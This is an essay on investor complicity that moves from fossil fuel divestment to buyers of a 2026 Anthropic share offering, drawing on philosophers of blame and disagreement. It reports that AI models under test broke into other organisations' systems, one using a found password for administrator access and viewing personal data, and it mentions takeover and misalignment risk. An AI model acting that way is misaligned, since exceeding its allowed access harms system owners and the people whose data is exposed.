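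Campaigners used to hope that selling shares would make it more expensive for companies to raise money. In theory it should, because the share price has to fall until somebody else is willing to buy, and a company with cheaper shares must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate that the effect is too small to change what companies build, and they detected no effect among companies whose environmental and social ratings had changed. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that clean and dirty shares rise and fall so closely together that some investors will hold more of the dirty ones for almost no extra return. Only about 2% of American stock market wealth was in socially conscious investments at the time, according to Gelfand (2021), so a much larger boycott might do more. For bonds, Kim and Pouget (2026),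 in *Do carbon emissions affect the cost of capital?*, find that heavy emitters' existing bonds trade at higher yields, but that on average the companies don't pay more to borrow when they issue new ones.

### Sandbu's three arguments

Sandbu, who devised the example of the burglar and his backer, asks whether shareholders are more responsible than bondholders for what a company does. He considers three possible reasons why they might be and thinks only the last works. He sets aside investors who don't know what they own, since ignorance is a separate excuse. His main example is the BP oil spill of 2010, when an explosion on a drilling rig killed eleven workers and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months.

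His first argument is about enabling:

1. Investors are responsible for a company's wrongs to the extent that their money makes those wrongs possible.
2. Money from shares makes more possible than money from bonds, or less, or the same.
3. Shareholders are therefore more responsible than bondholders, or less, or equally so.

Even the second step is hard to fill in. Shareholders' money is more useful to a company because the company never has to repay it. But a company that owes interest has to earn it, so it may be under more pressure to take any profitable work it can find, while a company with no debts could afford to give up a dirty business.

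Sandbu thinks the first step is the real problem. A large company raises money from so many people that no single investor enables anything, and people who buy existing shares give it no money. One could reply that buyers of existing shares help as a group, since people pay more for new shares that they can resell. Sandbu answers that the buyers of new shares still help far more. People who bought new BP shares decades ago would then be more to blame for the oil on Louisiana's beaches than the people who owned BP in 2010, which he finds unbelievable.

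Sandbu's point about small investors is too quick, because people can contribute to an outcome without making the difference, as each of the four voters in Katz's example did. Some investors also aren't small. Sandbu admits that a bank enables a borrower who can't get money elsewhere, and OpenAI's largest backer in 2019 seems to have enabled it in the same way.

The point about BP's early shareholders is not decisive either. A defender of the enabling argument can excuse someone who bought new shares in 1960, because he could hardly have foreseen a botched well in 2010 and many other people made choices in between. She can also say that the owners in 2010 had little to do with the spill, which is unbelievable only to someone who already thinks owners must answer for it.

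Sandbu's second argument is about benefit:

1. Investors are responsible for a company's wrongs to the extent that they stand to gain from them.
2. Shareholders have a claim on whatever profit is left after the company pays its debts, while bondholders get a fixed sum.
3. Shareholders are therefore more responsible.

But most shareholders expect to gain by selling their shares to others at a higher price. That price depends on the company's profits, so they gain from its conduct indirectly. So do people who have no connection with the company. Suppose an insurer promises to compensate BP's lenders if BP fails to repay them. The insurer keeps its fees as long as BP pays its debts, so it gains or loses with BP much as a lender does. Such contracts are called derivatives. Sandbu thinks it absurd to hold the insurer as responsible for the spill as someone who lent BP money.

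A defender could answer that shareholders, unlike the insurer, have a legal claim on BP itself. Sandbu replies that their complicity would then rest entirely on their tie to the company, not on their gain. This seems right about complicity, though people who gain from a wrong may still owe something to its victims.

The third argument is about delegation:

1. People are responsible for the wrongs that others commit on their behalf.
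2. The founders of a company jointly authorise its managers to use their capital for them, and anyone who later buys a share takes a founder's place.
3. A bondholder only has a contract with the company and authorises nobody.
4. Shareholders are therefore more responsible than bondholders.

Few shareholders know what their managers are doing from week to week, but they may still have authorised it. Sandbu illustrates this with an example from Margaret Gilbert. Peter and his wife Rita agree that she will plan their holiday. Peter is then committed to going where she has decided, even while he is still asking her where that is. In the same way, BP's shareholders could authorise its managers to choose where to drill without ever hearing of the well that exploded.

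Sandbu thinks bondholders have a different and lighter kind of responsibility than shareholders. But he thinks a company could still do something so serious that its bondholders ought to sell.

### Whether shareholders really delegate

The weakest part of the delegation argument is the idea that a buyer takes a founder's place. Peter and Rita talked to each other, but somebody who buys BP shares has agreed on nothing with the people who set up the company in 1909, and may sell the shares within hours. Sandbu regards this step as less controversial than the claim about the founders, but it needs more defence than he gives it. The best defence is probably that the buyer accepts a position whose terms she knows. Someone who takes over a lease must follow its rules even though she never met the first tenant, but she isn't to blame for a window he broke. Likewise, a person who bought BP shares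 in 2011 isn't to blame for the 2010 spill.

Shares without votes are a further difficulty, since Sandbu says that shareholders delegate partly by voting for the managers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a class of such shares. Somebody who buys one never had a say to delegate, unlike Peter, who would be giving his up if he let Rita plan every holiday for the rest of their lives. The buyer has a claim on profits from people who kept the authority for themselves, which makes her look more like a bondholder whose interest goes up and down.

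If shareholders have accepted majority rule, perhaps the company still acts for them when they vote against the managers and lose, much as a government acts for citizens who voted for the opposition. But Thomas Hobbes, whom Sandbu cites in support, held that people own their representative's actions only as far as they authorised them. In 2026 Ethos and other investors put forward a resolution at BP, and the company refused to let shareholders vote on it, according to IPE. It is hard to argue that BP's managers were acting on these investors' authority on a matter the managers had kept off the ballot.

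A dissenting shareholder can also sell her shares, whereas an opposition voter usually can't leave without emigrating. If the shareholder loses every vote for ten years and still doesn't sell, people may reasonably ask why. Dissent seems to reduce a shareholder's blame only while it has some prospect of success.

Like Smith, several legal scholars object that shareholders don't own the company and that its directors are not their agents in law. Sandbu accepts the law but denies that it settles the moral question. People who found a company give up control of their capital because they think managers will use it for the founders' aims. He also denies that acting for shareholders obliges managers to make as much money as possible. An agent can't acquire permissions that the people he acts for lack, so if it would be wrong for shareholders to foul a beach to save money, it is wrong for managers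 to do it for them.

Kutz raised a different objection, which is that companies seldom intend harms such as climate change. These are unwanted side effects of legitimate business. He would therefore ask whether investors should bear a special share of the cost of changing course, which is easier to justify than blaming them. Something like this happened after the spill, when BP set up a $20 billion fund for claims and paid no dividends for the rest of 2010. Its bondholders still collected their interest. Shareholders bore the cost first because shares absorb losses before bonds do, and nobody had to show that the shareholders had done anything wrong.

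Sandbu replies that companies do sometimes commit outright wrongs, for which somebody deserves blame. He also replies that Kutz's proposal is mainly about what governments may charge investors, whereas a person deciding whether to buy oil shares wants to know what she should do. The second reply is stronger, because a carbon tax might fall on her fairly whether or not she ought to own the shares, and there may be no such tax when she has to choose.

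### Why a new bond can matter more than an old share

On Sandbu's account, the members of the Swiss association are giving up the security that implicates them more weakly and keeping the one that implicates them more strongly. The association, however, wants to reduce the money that reaches the companies, and its reasons do not concern whom the companies represent.

University of Cambridge researchers argue for concentrating on debt. They say that bonds and bank loans provide about 90% of new finance for fossil fuel expansion, and that investors buy a higher proportion of their bonds than of their shares directly from the company. *Evidence-based climate impact*, the paper that led to the university's work on bonds, finds that investors nevertheless apply their climate exclusions overwhelmingly to listed shares, where exclusions are unlikely to change what companies do. Bonds also fall due,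 as South Africa's loans did, so a company that sold ten-year bonds in 2016 has to repay them in 2026, usually by selling new ones.

Suppose an oil company wants to borrow $1 billion and investors order $1.2 billion of its bonds. If funds that would have ordered $300 million stay away, orders fall to $900 million, and the company must borrow less or pay more interest. If investors had ordered $4 billion, the same refusal would change nothing. According to the Swiss association's managing director, quoted by IPE, investment banks want orders to far exceed the bonds on sale, and will shrink an issue to maintain that excess. If so, a boycott would have some effect even while orders still exceeded the amount on sale.

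The evidence so far is less encouraging. Kim and Pouget found no average penalty on new bonds. *Too-big-to-strand?* finds that fossil fuel companies replace bonds with bank loans as the risk of strict climate policy rises, because banks, unlike bond investors, don't charge for that risk. Cambridge seems to have anticipated this. It has withdrawn £135 million so far from banks that finance the industry, according to Varsity's *University begins divestment from banks financing fossil fuels*.

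Even a successful boycott might backfire. Cordt, Daubanes and Ma modelled oil projects in the United States and Canada and found that a modest rise in the cost of capital increases production, because it makes distant profits worth less today. A company that needs an 8% return values $100 in ten years' time at about $46 today. If it needs 10%, the same $100 is worth only about $39, so the company would rather pump sooner. In the model, production falls only if the cost of capital rises unrealistically far.

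These findings bear on how much good a refusal does. They don't show that the campaigners are wrong about who helps the company, since a lender still supplies money that a rival lender would have supplied. Contribution and delegation simply pick out different investors:

| Holding | Does the company get new money? | Does the company act for the holder, on Sandbu's view? |
|---|---|---|
| New share | Yes | Yes |
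| New bond or loan | Yes | No |
| Existing share | No | Yes |
| Existing bond | No | No |

Sandbu and the campaigners agree about the first and last rows but disagree about how to rank the two in the middle. The campaigners seem closer to the truth. Someone who buys a new bond to pay for an oil field has helped to finance it, and it is hard to believe that she has less to answer for than someone who bought ten existing shares from another investor. The shareholder has a vote and perhaps a duty to use it, but that responsibility concerns what she does with the shares, and she has little to answer for in having bought them.

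The campaign's premise doesn't support its shift to targeting debt. If the wrong is profiting, an investor who sells her oil shares after thirty good years doesn't undo it, because she keeps the money. The objection to buying new bonds is that it helps the companies, and that would hold even for a lender who lost everything.

### How the two hazards differ

Like oil, frontier AI is lawful and popular. The two differ mainly in how they cause harm. Each tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet slightly, whoever emits it, and the damage builds up over decades. The worst harm people fear from AI could be sudden, and a single lab could cause it.

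This changes what a small reduction in funding achieves. If a boycott cuts one oil company's output by 1% and its rivals make up four-fifths of the shortfall, emissions still fall by a fifth of the cut, and the climate is very slightly better off. If a boycott cuts a lab's budget by 1%, the lab may train the same model, just as dangerous, a few days later. Or the lost money might have paid for one more safety test, or for the one training run that would have gone wrong. The effect of refusing to fund a lab is much harder to predict, and could easily be nothing.

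Investors in oil also have time to learn. The Swiss association spent years talking to oil companies before it stopped lending to them, and although the delay did some damage, people could measure that damage as it happened. An investor who plans to press an AI lab for years and sell if it doesn't listen is assuming that signs of failure will appear before the catastrophe.

Oil companies often say that their customers share the blame, and they are partly right. Most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil is released when customers burn it. A motorist's trip therefore adds to the harm even if her payment is too small to affect the company. An investor in the company, by contrast, can say that he helped to supply something that other people chose to burn.

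Someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe is in a different position. If the lab later loses control of a powerful model, her request will have played no part in it. She contributed only her subscription fee, which makes her more like the shopper in another of Katz's examples. Carla buys a dress made by enslaved children from a chain that sells a million such dresses a year and would stop only if sales fell below ten thousand. Katz thinks her purchase still contributes to the wrong, but so slightly that her complicity is usually not enough to show that buying the dress was wrong overall. But when customers use a model to plan an attack, they commit the wrong themselves, and the lab may be the one that helped.

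So an AI lab's investors can't shift much of the blame for a runaway model onto its users, as oil investors may try to do with motorists. Even if they could, it wouldn't help them much, because a motorist's guilt doesn't reduce the guilt of the person who paid for the well.

### New shares, debt and traded stock in an AI lab

If frontier development is wrong, investors who buy a lab's new voting shares are responsible on both accounts, because they give the lab money and its managers act for them. The delegation argument fits Anthropic's first backers especially well, because they joined the founders near the start and were few enough to discuss what the company was for. It fits the suppliers who bought new shares privately in November less well, since their shares carry almost no votes. That hardly matters on the campaigners' account, because the suppliers' money still reached Anthropic.

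A shareholder in Anthropic might appeal to Hobbes and say that she authorised its managers only to develop AI for humanity's benefit, so anything reckless they do exceeds their authority. This could excuse her if they secretly abandoned their safety rules, but not if the wrong is building frontier models at all under present conditions, since she authorised them to do that.

Sandbu's view leads to its strangest results when applied to debt. Broadcom is taking Anthropic's notes in place of rent, and this delegates nothing to Anthropic's managers. Sandbu's argument therefore gives Broadcom, as a lender, a lighter kind of responsibility than a retired teacher with ten shares, although Broadcom's credit lets Anthropic run the chips and the teacher's money went to the investor who sold the shares. Sandbu allows that a direct loan may be closer to a share than to a bond, because lenders can set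 conditions on what the borrower does. But if conditions and large sums make a lender responsible, representation isn't the only thing that matters.

Debt may also make a lab less able to stop. At 9% a year, compounded quarterly, the full $42 billion of Broadcom's notes would grow by about $3.9 billion in the first year. A lab that wanted to pause training for a year could disappoint its shareholders, who have no right to a dividend, but it would need its lenders' consent to delay payment. Anyone who worries that labs will feel unable to slow down has some reason to think that $1 billion of debt is worse than $1 billion of new shares, even though both buy the same number of chips.

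Buying existing stock gives the lab no money directly. It does help hold up the share price, which lets the lab raise more from each new share and makes the shares it pays its staff more valuable. But if years of divestment by large institutions have had no detectable effect on what oil companies pay for capital, one person's purchase of ten shares can hardly have much effect on a lab. The buyer also gets a few votes, which she can use against the lab's managers if she thinks it is taking unjustified risks.

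## Anthropic's share offering and disagreement about the risk

The people who bought new shares in Anthropic's public offering gave money to the company itself, not to earlier shareholders, after it had told them in writing that advanced AI might be catastrophic for humanity. Many evidently thought the danger was small, or not their concern. If the danger really is small, Anthropic may be doing nothing wrong, and its investors don't need an excuse. If it is large, their blame depends partly on whether they had good reason to think it was small.

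The offering began on 19 November 2026 with 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Further sales brought the total to $93.5 billion by the time it closed. No company had raised as much by going public. The shares ended their first day at $97.17, which made Anthropic worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times.

### What Anthropic told buyers

Companies that sell shares to the American public have to list whatever might cost investors money. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The list from SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that went public in June, took up only 38 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's list at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600.

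Many of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 concern ordinary matters such as losing staff or large customers. But the company also warned that advanced AI systems, without enough safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a model that went wrong could undermine the research meant to detect the problem. The company also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

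Some of the warnings are about things that have already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' real computer systems while the company was testing their hacking skills. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had set them.

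Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published six weeks before the filing, included mock warnings of the kind lawyers might write for such a document. The first was that nobody could guarantee the company's products wouldn't "precipitate the collapse of civilization". The filing's actual wording is duller but not very different in substance. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, to sound like a normal company.

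A list like this is poor evidence of how likely a company thinks a disaster is. People who buy shares in an American public offering can sue if the company left out an important fact, so its lawyers have good reason to mention anything that might go wrong. Amodei's estimate, which Nolan gives as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, is much better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

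The list doesn't prove that buyers knew about the danger either. It would take almost five hours to read at an ordinary pace, and few people can have read it all. A court may treat a buyer as warned even if she never opened the document, because the court has to decide who bears a financial loss. But calling her complicit because of what she knew requires showing that she knew about the danger, or that she could and should have. The warning helps to show this, because it was free to read and newspapers put the most alarming part in their headlines. A buyer who knew of the warning can still say that she didn't believe it.

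The investor can claim to have accepted the risk only on her own behalf. Anthropic warned her about what might happen to her savings, and she agreed to bear that loss when she bought the shares, but a farmer in Fiji who might die in the same catastrophe never agreed to that risk.

### How investors responded

Shortly before the offering, Anthropic insiders said publicly that AI might destroy humanity. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reports some reactions from the financial world. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings company S&P, answered "No" when asked if investors cared, and said the question didn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought such warnings might even help, since companies and governments that believe AI is dangerous will have to spend on AI to defend themselves. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at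 Siebert, worried more about a blunder like the faulty update that wiped out a good part of the software company CrowdStrike's market value.

This is sound as financial reasoning. A 10% chance that everyone dies would take about a tenth off the value of Anthropic's shares, but it would do the same to shares in a supermarket, so it gives an investor no reason to prefer the supermarket. She also can't treat Anthropic's high share price as a sign that the danger is small, because the price would be high as long as investors expected good profits in the futures where they survive.

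Other investors did object. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the group's efforts to make pension funds cautious about AI offerings. In October the group, which works with union pension funds, wrote to three of the banks handling the sale, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, urging them to postpone it. On 10 November it advised prospective buyers to be cautious. It had also asked Anthropic to wait because of safety concerns, according to Investing.com's *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*.

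Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, made a similar request on behalf of a city pension fund. He wanted Anthropic to resolve concerns about its governance, its safety and the pace of development before the offering, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Analysts of environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks were also uneasy. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*, writes that researchers and investors were raising concerns shortly before the sale.

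These cautions were at least partly about protecting investors. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer 2026) is almost entirely about that. Scherer points to nearly $900 billion of spending commitments and fears that workers and retirees will be left with the losses. On his account, a retired teacher with ten newly issued shares may be a victim of the offering, though someone else may consider her an accomplice. She could be both, just as a person who finances a burglar can be complicit in the burglary and still lose her money.

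### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They object that the company warns about AI systems that improve themselves while racing to build them first. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping in February its commitments to pause whether or not its rivals did, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

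*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include several leading moral philosophers, among them Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and Christopher Kutz. Kutz's earlier lenient verdict on shareholders is hard to apply to a company whose main business he considers reckless, though he didn't say by signing that Anthropic's shareholders are complicit.

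The signatures are weaker evidence about the size of the danger than they might appear. Some signatories expect advanced AI to kill everyone, while another, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". They share a distrust of Anthropic and of the idea that its dominance would be good for the world. A few also work for companies that compete with Anthropic or might want to.

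### The case for buying

Anthropic defends its growth by arguing that the world is safer if careful labs are at the front. A lab needs enormous computing power to stay there, so on this view investors' money also pays for safety. Ortutay notes that Anthropic, in its filing, presents the offering itself as a step towards reducing the risks. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Amodei said before ringing the opening bell that AI will go very differently depending on whether people neglect safety or are obsessed with it. The seven founders also plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit.

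The offering also raises the narrower question of whether selling shares to the public makes Anthropic more or less careful. Public companies have to disclose more, and without the filing few people would have heard about the four models' break-ins. But Mills points out that public investors will press Anthropic to build better models than its competitors, which could conflict with its safety commitments.

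Anthropic's position on slowing down is also conditional. Fortune (2026) reports that it urged an industry-wide pause in June 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the filing shows that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that its core plan is to have AI do the work of improving AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. These positions are consistent, just as a government can sincerely want a treaty abolishing nuclear missiles and keep its own until the others sign. But some of the care that might lead an investor to buy Anthropic's shares depends on what OpenAI and Google do.

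Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, offers a different reason for the public to own AI companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, while selling shares to investors all over the world. He adds that the companies would need stronger corporate governance and a government that sets rules for responsible development. He argues that a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb would exclude most of humanity, and that governments might take too long to agree on a joint international laboratory, whereas stock markets already exist. If people in many countries own part of the leading company, they will share in its profits, and their governments may have less reason to fear it.

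Anthropic's offering fits only part of this proposal. Most people in the world have no money to invest, and the new owners have little control because, as Mowshowitz explains, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company. Bostrom's argument is also mainly about how to organise the development of such AI, so someone could accept it and still think that nobody should be developing it yet. Wide ownership may even make development harder to stop, because if a hundred million voters hold AI shares, a government that slows the labs down will cost all of them money. Norway's parliament, for example, suspended the ethical rules of the country's oil fund largely to protect technology shares that the fund already owned.

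### What people disagree about

An investor might deny that Anthropic wrongs anyone, on the grounds that the danger is tiny. She might instead accept that the danger is real but think the benefits are worth it, or think that AI development in general is reckless but that Anthropic makes it less reckless. Evidence that settles one of these disagreements may have no bearing on the others.

Estimates of the danger vary widely, even among people who study it. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he thinks current models pose little risk (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The typical "superforecaster",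 someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

Recent forecasts are no closer together. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts that spring when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer, assuming this happens this century, was 2050. Critics also doubt Anthropic's warning that AI may soon build its own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

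In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Investors who worry only about the models of July 2026 can take some comfort from the review. But people who bought new shares in November were paying for later models, and METR's main reason for reassurance gets weaker as the models improve.

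People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to accept it. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year. If people value every doubling of income as much as the one before, they should keep using it for about 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer but carry a one in three risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop within a few years or never begin. Jones also finds that people should accept more danger if AI would let them live much longer. His calculation treats humanity as one person deciding for herself, whereas an AI company and its shareholders would be deciding for other people too.

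Whether one lab makes things better is also a factual question, but the answer depends on what would happen without that lab, which nobody can observe. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic's safety methods outweigh any rush it causes among its rivals.

On most views, Anthropic wrongs the public only if its critics are right about all three questions. An investor who thinks they are 60% likely to be right about each, and who treats the questions as independent, would give them only a 22% chance of being right about all three. The real figure should be higher, because a larger danger is also harder to justify. Even at 22%, she would be taking a serious risk of helping to endanger everyone alive.

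### When a mistaken belief excuses

Suppose the critics are right, and the investor sincerely believes they are wrong. The philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks sincere ignorance excuses people much more often than we assume. He argues that if someone does wrong because she doesn't know better, she is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing. Her ignorance presumably came from an earlier failure, such as not reading a report. But she is to blame for that failure only if she knew at the time that she ought to read it, and if she didn't know, we have to look for a still earlier failure. She is to blame only if, at some point in this chain, she did something she knew was wrong. Rosen's best-known example is an ancient slaveholder whose whole society took slavery for granted. He terribly wronged the people he owned, but his ignorance may not trace back to anything he knew was wrong.

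On this view, an investor is not to blame if she reads Anthropic's warnings, thinks them over honestly and concludes that the danger is tiny, however wrong she is. Rosen accepts that this means we will rarely be confident that anyone is to blame for anything. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject his argument. A driver who has never thought about his brakes, and so never knowingly neglected them, still seems blameworthy when they fail.

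Others accept that factual mistakes can excuse people but deny that moral mistakes do. Elizabeth Harman, for instance, argues that a person who knows what he is doing to others isn't excused by believing it is permissible. If she is right, whether investors in AI are excused depends partly on the kind of mistake they make. An investor who thinks there is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, when the evidence supports 10%, has made a factual mistake that might excuse her. If she agrees that the chance is 10% but thinks it is fine to risk other people's lives to get richer, her mistake is moral, and it is much harder to see why it should excuse her.

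Holly Smith (not the Smith who wrote about shareowners) discusses people whose ignorance is their own fault. In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates his failure to read from the later treatment and asks whether he is to blame only for not reading or also for the baby's injury. Either way he is to blame for something, and he can't defend himself just by saying he meant well when he turned on the oxygen.

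Fund managers who never ask whether an AI company might cause a catastrophe are partly like the doctor. Investigating is their job, and they have staff and access to the company's executives. But the doctor would have found a clear answer in his journal, while a manager who spent a month on the question would have found that experts disagree. Failing to ask therefore explains why a manager felt confident, but not why she was mistaken.

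People can also choose not to find out. In 1976 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of a man named Jewell, who had driven a car with marijuana in a hidden compartment across the border from Mexico. He knew about the compartment but said he hadn't known what was in it. The Supreme Court later held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. The philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that such a person is sometimes as culpable as one who knows, depending on how serious her failure to inform herself was.

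An investor comes close to this if she suspects that AI labs are endangering everyone and stops reading about it so that she can buy the shares in peace. The investors Sarma described seem to ignore the question of risk because it has little to do with revenue, which is probably indifference rather than self-deception. Indifference may not be the lesser fault when other people could die.

### Caution when the answer is unknown

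If inquiry can only make an investor less certain, she needs to know what to do while she is uncertain. Alexander Guerrero's *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), written partly in reply to Rosen, proposes a duty of caution. He argues that a person who knows she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status is to blame for killing it, unless she thinks something of real moral importance compels her to. His cases include animals, but a simpler example is a hunter who hears a rustle and thinks it may be a deer or a child. If he shoots, he can't excuse himself by saying that he sincerely thought a deer more likely.

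Guerrero's principle is about killing, but the reasoning behind it extends to other grave risks. How much caution a person owes depends on how bad the mistake would be and how much she would have to give up to avoid it. Someone who wants a good return usually doesn't give up much by buying shares in other companies instead of Anthropic. She can't plausibly say that anything of great moral importance compels her to buy.

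The principle is less helpful to an investor who believes that Anthropic makes the world safer. If she is right, declining to invest is the dangerous choice, and she can't escape the risk of a terrible mistake by doing nothing. But this argument works only if her money makes a difference. A backer in 2021 could plausibly have claimed that it did. In November 2026 Anthropic had far more orders than shares to sell, so a fund that declined to invest would not have weakened Anthropic's safety research.

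The duty could also demand too much. Almost any investment might contribute to something terrible, and a person who refused to act until she had ruled this out would never invest. The duty applies when people in a position to know give a specific and serious warning, and Anthropic's own staff are in such a position.

### What to make of other people's estimates

Critics may also ask the investor why she trusts her own judgment over that of people who studied the same evidence and reached much more alarming conclusions. The philosopher David Christensen describes two friends who often divide restaurant bills in their heads and are equally good at it. One evening, one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. It would be strange for either to remain confident, and each should think the other's answer about as likely as her own. Adam Elga defends a general rule of this kind, known as the equal weight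 view. Thomas Kelly disagrees because one friend may have reasoned correctly from the figures, and he thinks that should count for something.

Four equally informed people might put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, an average of about 6.5%. If the investor is the one who said 0.1%, the other three average about 8.7%, so giving their judgment even a little weight raises her estimate a great deal.

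| Weight she gives the other three together | Her new estimate | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1% | 0.19% | 15 million |
| 10% | 0.96% | 77 million |
| 50% | 4.4% | 351 million |
| 75% (an equal say for all four) | 6.5% | 522 million |

To stay below 0.2%, she has to give the other three a combined weight of less than about 1.2%, which means treating each of them as less than one two-hundredth as reliable as herself. She might have a good reason for doing so, but she needs to say what it is.

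One possible reason is that the others aren't independent. If all three got their views from the same book, she could count them as one person, but that still gives them half the weight and leaves her at 4.4%. She might also suspect that people who were already frightened of AI are more likely to study its dangers. That is a fair reason to discount their views somewhat, but it also applies to people who went into AI investing because they were already optimistic.

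Elga allows a broader exception for disputes as tangled as the one over abortion. He thinks people on the two sides disagree about so many connected matters that neither side has to regard the other as equally reliable. AI may be like this, because someone who gives a 20% chance of extinction usually also disagrees with the investor about how minds work and how companies behave. But Christensen would insist that the investor find a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed conclusion. She couldn't dismiss people who say 20% merely by assuming that anyone who says so must be a poor judge of AI.

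She could also object that a simple average gives a lot of influence to whoever names the largest number. If she instead multiplies the odds together and takes the fourth root, the result is about 1.9%, which is much lower than 6.5% but still 19 times her own estimate.

The same reasoning applies to the person who said 20%, who should lower his estimate, perhaps by a lot. A critic who accuses investors of ignoring other people's opinions can't consistently ignore the investors' opinions. No average shows whether a 6.5% or 1.9% chance of extinction is worth taking, which is partly a moral question, or whether Anthropic raises or lowers that chance.

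### Owning shares and judging the danger

An investor has a further reason to doubt her own estimate. In an experiment published in 1995 by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people read the file of a lawsuit over a road accident. Each person took one side and privately guessed how much the judge had awarded. The claimants' guesses averaged nearly $19,000 more than the defendants' when participants knew their side before reading the file, but only about $7,000 more when they learned it afterwards. Already having an interest in the case changed how participants read the evidence, even though they weren't lying about it.

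This suggests that an investor should make up her mind about the danger before she buys, since reassuring articles will come as a relief once she owns the shares. Wei Dai cited fear of this bias as one reason for not investing in Anthropic in 2021. An investor who already owns shares should probably give her own opinion less weight than the others'. In the example above, giving herself half a vote raises the average only from 6.5% to about 7.4%, because her full vote had little effect on it.

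Interests can distort the alarming estimates too. A safety researcher's grants depend on people thinking that AI is dangerous, and a rival company gains if the public distrusts Anthropic. Anthropic's own employees may be speaking against their interests when they warn about AI, but this is less clear if Singh is right that such warnings help sales. Bias is a reason to look for estimates from people with little at stake, but it doesn't show that those who stand to profit are wrong.

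Investors can reasonably reply that governments allow the labs to operate and that many experts who have spent years on the subject think the danger is small. If those officials and experts have an excuse for being mistaken, so does a teacher who puts $10,000 of her savings into Anthropic, since she has far less time and expertise, and far less influence over what happens.

This seems right about the teacher, if she relies on the experts in good faith. A patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's advice isn't to blame if the doctor is mistaken. But a patient who consults four doctors and listens only to the one who tells her what she wants to hear isn't relying on medical advice. The teacher, too, has to consider all the experts, including those at Anthropic who put the chance of extinction above 10%.

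She also shouldn't take the Securities and Exchange Commission's failure to stop Anthropic's offering as evidence that the company's products are safe for humanity. The commission, which oversees share offerings in the United States, checks whether companies disclose what the law requires, not whether their products are safe. Regulators who ignored a serious danger might also have no excuse.

The teacher's excuse is weaker for large funds. A fund that ordered a billion dollars of Anthropic's stock could have paid someone to study the danger for months. If its managers never raised the subject because it had no bearing on revenue, they can't say they relied on the experts, because they never asked what the experts thought.
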